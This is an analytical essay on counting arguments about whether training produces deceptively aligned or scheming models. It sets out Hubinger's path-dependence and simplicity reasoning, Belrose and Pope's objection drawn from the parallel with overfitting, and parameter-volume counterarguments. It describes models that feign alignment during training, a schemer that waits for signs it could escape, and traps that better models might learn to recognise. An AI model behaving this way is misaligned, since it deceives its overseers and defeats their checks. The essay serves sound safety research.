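With high path dependence, the kind of model that training produces depends on how quickly each step towards it improves performance. Early in training, the model picks up proxies, which are goals that correlate with the intended one, such as going right instead of getting the coin. To become internally aligned, it must perfect these proxies before it learns that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for a complex objective, because improving the proxies has diminishing returns while learning about the world brings large early gains. A corrigibly aligned model needs many small corrections to its pointer to the intended goal, and it loses performance whenever that pointer is slightly wrong.

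In his view, extending a proxy goal into the long term is a simple change that can lead to deceptive alignment. A model whose goal is to get coins forever, and which can represent how training works, can infer that it should behave as its trainers want for now. It can then use all its information about the training objective at once. After that, its real goal no longer affects its performance, so gradient descent puts almost no pressure on that goal to change.

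For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger considers simplicity and speed. He divides a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. The three kinds of model he considers need similar knowledge and planning, so he compares only how much information it takes to specify each one's goal. An internally aligned model must contain the whole training objective, which may be complex, while a deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, however simple. The comparison therefore favours deception more as the training objective becomes more complex.

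A bias towards speed favours the other two kinds, because a deceptively aligned model needs extra reasoning to get from its own goal to the behaviour its trainers want. Hubinger expects this to matter less. He points to experiments in which the smallest network that fits the training data has the worst test performance, and infers that training that strongly favoured less computation would generalise badly.

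The comparison of goals may leave out part of what deception requires, because a deceptively aligned model also has to identify what its trainers want accurately enough to satisfy them in every training situation. Hubinger answers that the model works this out while running, so its weights need not contain it. Whether this is simpler than a pointer depends on how networks represent goals and knowledge, which the three-part picture assumes but does not test. He acknowledges that real models will probably be a messier mixture.

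He does not claim to know how strong the bias is. He measures it in bits, as log odds in base 2. If training favours deception by 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour, and he thinks a modest change to training might be enough to reverse them. At 10,000 bits, the odds would be about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1, and developers might have to redesign training completely.

### The parallel with overfitting

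Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, while one that only memorises its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are more functions that only fit the training data than functions that generalise, so by this reasoning SGD should find one that doesn't generalise.

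Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions from pairs to sums give correct answers on all 992 training problems. A function drawn uniformly from these would have about a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering a new problem correctly, yet trained networks do generalise. By the same reasoning, wider networks should generalise worse because they can compute more functions, but they usually generalise better.

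Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50%. They say the hazy argument has the same flaw, because it spreads probability over an ill-defined set of "ways" a model could turn out.

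Belrose and Pope also consider a defence of the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to quantities that explain the others. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal explained its behaviour, we might be able to count goals even though we cannot count behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that networks trained as a whole are unlikely to have such a slot, because keeping general abilities ready for goals that training never uses takes a lot of resources. They think a "goal" is usually just our summary of a pattern of behaviour.

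Even a system with an explicit internal score may not pursue it coherently. In one thought experiment, a hospital planner generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would exploit the classifier's mistakes, perhaps by telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, but it would not hack the server to lower the score. An internal objective therefore need not produce scheming, though a model trained to carry out long tasks in the world might use its objectives differently.

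Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% assumes a capable model that pursues goals and understands its situation, so the two estimates do not directly contradict each other.

### Counting parameters instead

In the discussion that followed the essay, Hubinger and others defended a corrected argument that counts the weight settings or programs that produce each kind of model. More of these produce a simple function than a complex one, so the argument does not predict that networks will memorise. The rule for addition can be more likely than all the memorising functions together, even though it is only one function.

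Whether the corrected argument predicts schemers depends on volumes, which we can't infer from the number of goals. Suppose one well-behaved function has a prior probability of 10⁻³⁰, and there are 10¹² scheming functions. If each scheming function has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the well-behaved function is 100 million times as likely as all of them together. If each has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the scheming functions together are 100 times as likely as the well-behaved one.

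One participant asks what counting the possibilities contributes once we weight each one by its simplicity. Another answers that we still have to add up the weighted possibilities, and that under any reasonable weighting most of the total will go to goals people do not want, so the disagreement is then about the weights.

Another commenter points out that random weights almost never produce a network that can plan a deception. Counting parameter settings is therefore evidence against scheming unless we first assume a model with that ability. Defenders do assume it, because they are asking about very capable future systems. The comparison is then between schemers and non-schemers among capable models that do well in training. Such models occupy a tiny and unusual part of parameter space, where results about typical random networks may not apply.

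*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) continued the exchange and illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. We cannot say which answer is right without knowing how someone draws the chord.

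Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post's author gives counting arguments some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. A commenter objects that almost any way of assigning probabilities to goals makes friendly ones unlikely, unless we build in a preference for them. The author replies that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. To know whether training similarly favours friendly goals, we have to study training itself.

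### What each side assumes about SGD

The original counting argument depends on SGD reaching each suitable goal about equally often. The addition example shows that the corresponding assumption about functions is false, so there is little reason to accept the assumption about goals without evidence, though it could still be true.

The corrected argument assumes that training reaches each kind of model roughly in proportion to the volume of parameter space it fills. Researchers have tested this on small networks and found close agreement in some experiments and clear failures in others. The argument also assumes that, among capable models that do well in training, schemers fill more of the parameter space than non-schemers. None of the participants reports measuring this, and the local-volume method could measure only the region around a known schemer.

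Hubinger's case for high path dependence assumes that the change to a long-term goal is easy for SGD to make and immediately rewarding. To test this, researchers would have to track how a model's goals develop during training, and Hubinger said in 2022 that they lacked the tools to do so. The BERT experiments show that chance can affect which rule a model learns, but they don't show that SGD tends to take the route he describes.

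Belrose and Pope need evidence that SGD disfavours schemers to justify a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. The failure of the counting argument is not enough on its own. Good generalisation on ordinary test inputs is not evidence against schemers either, because a schemer would also do well on those inputs.

The essay also briefly gives more direct reasons to doubt that training would produce a schemer. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must suddenly change its behaviour in response to subtle signs that it could escape. It also argues that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of reasoning would be hard to carry out. These claims are testable, but the essay does not test them on models capable of scheming. A language model must already react strongly to small changes in its input, such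 as the word "not", so a general preference for smooth functions may not rule out the sudden change in behaviour that scheming requires.

Researchers could in principle test the prediction directly by repeating the training run and giving each resulting model a false opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects such traps to catch some early schemers but to fail as models get better at recognising them. If the traps miss most schemers, runs without a detection would provide little evidence about how common scheming is.
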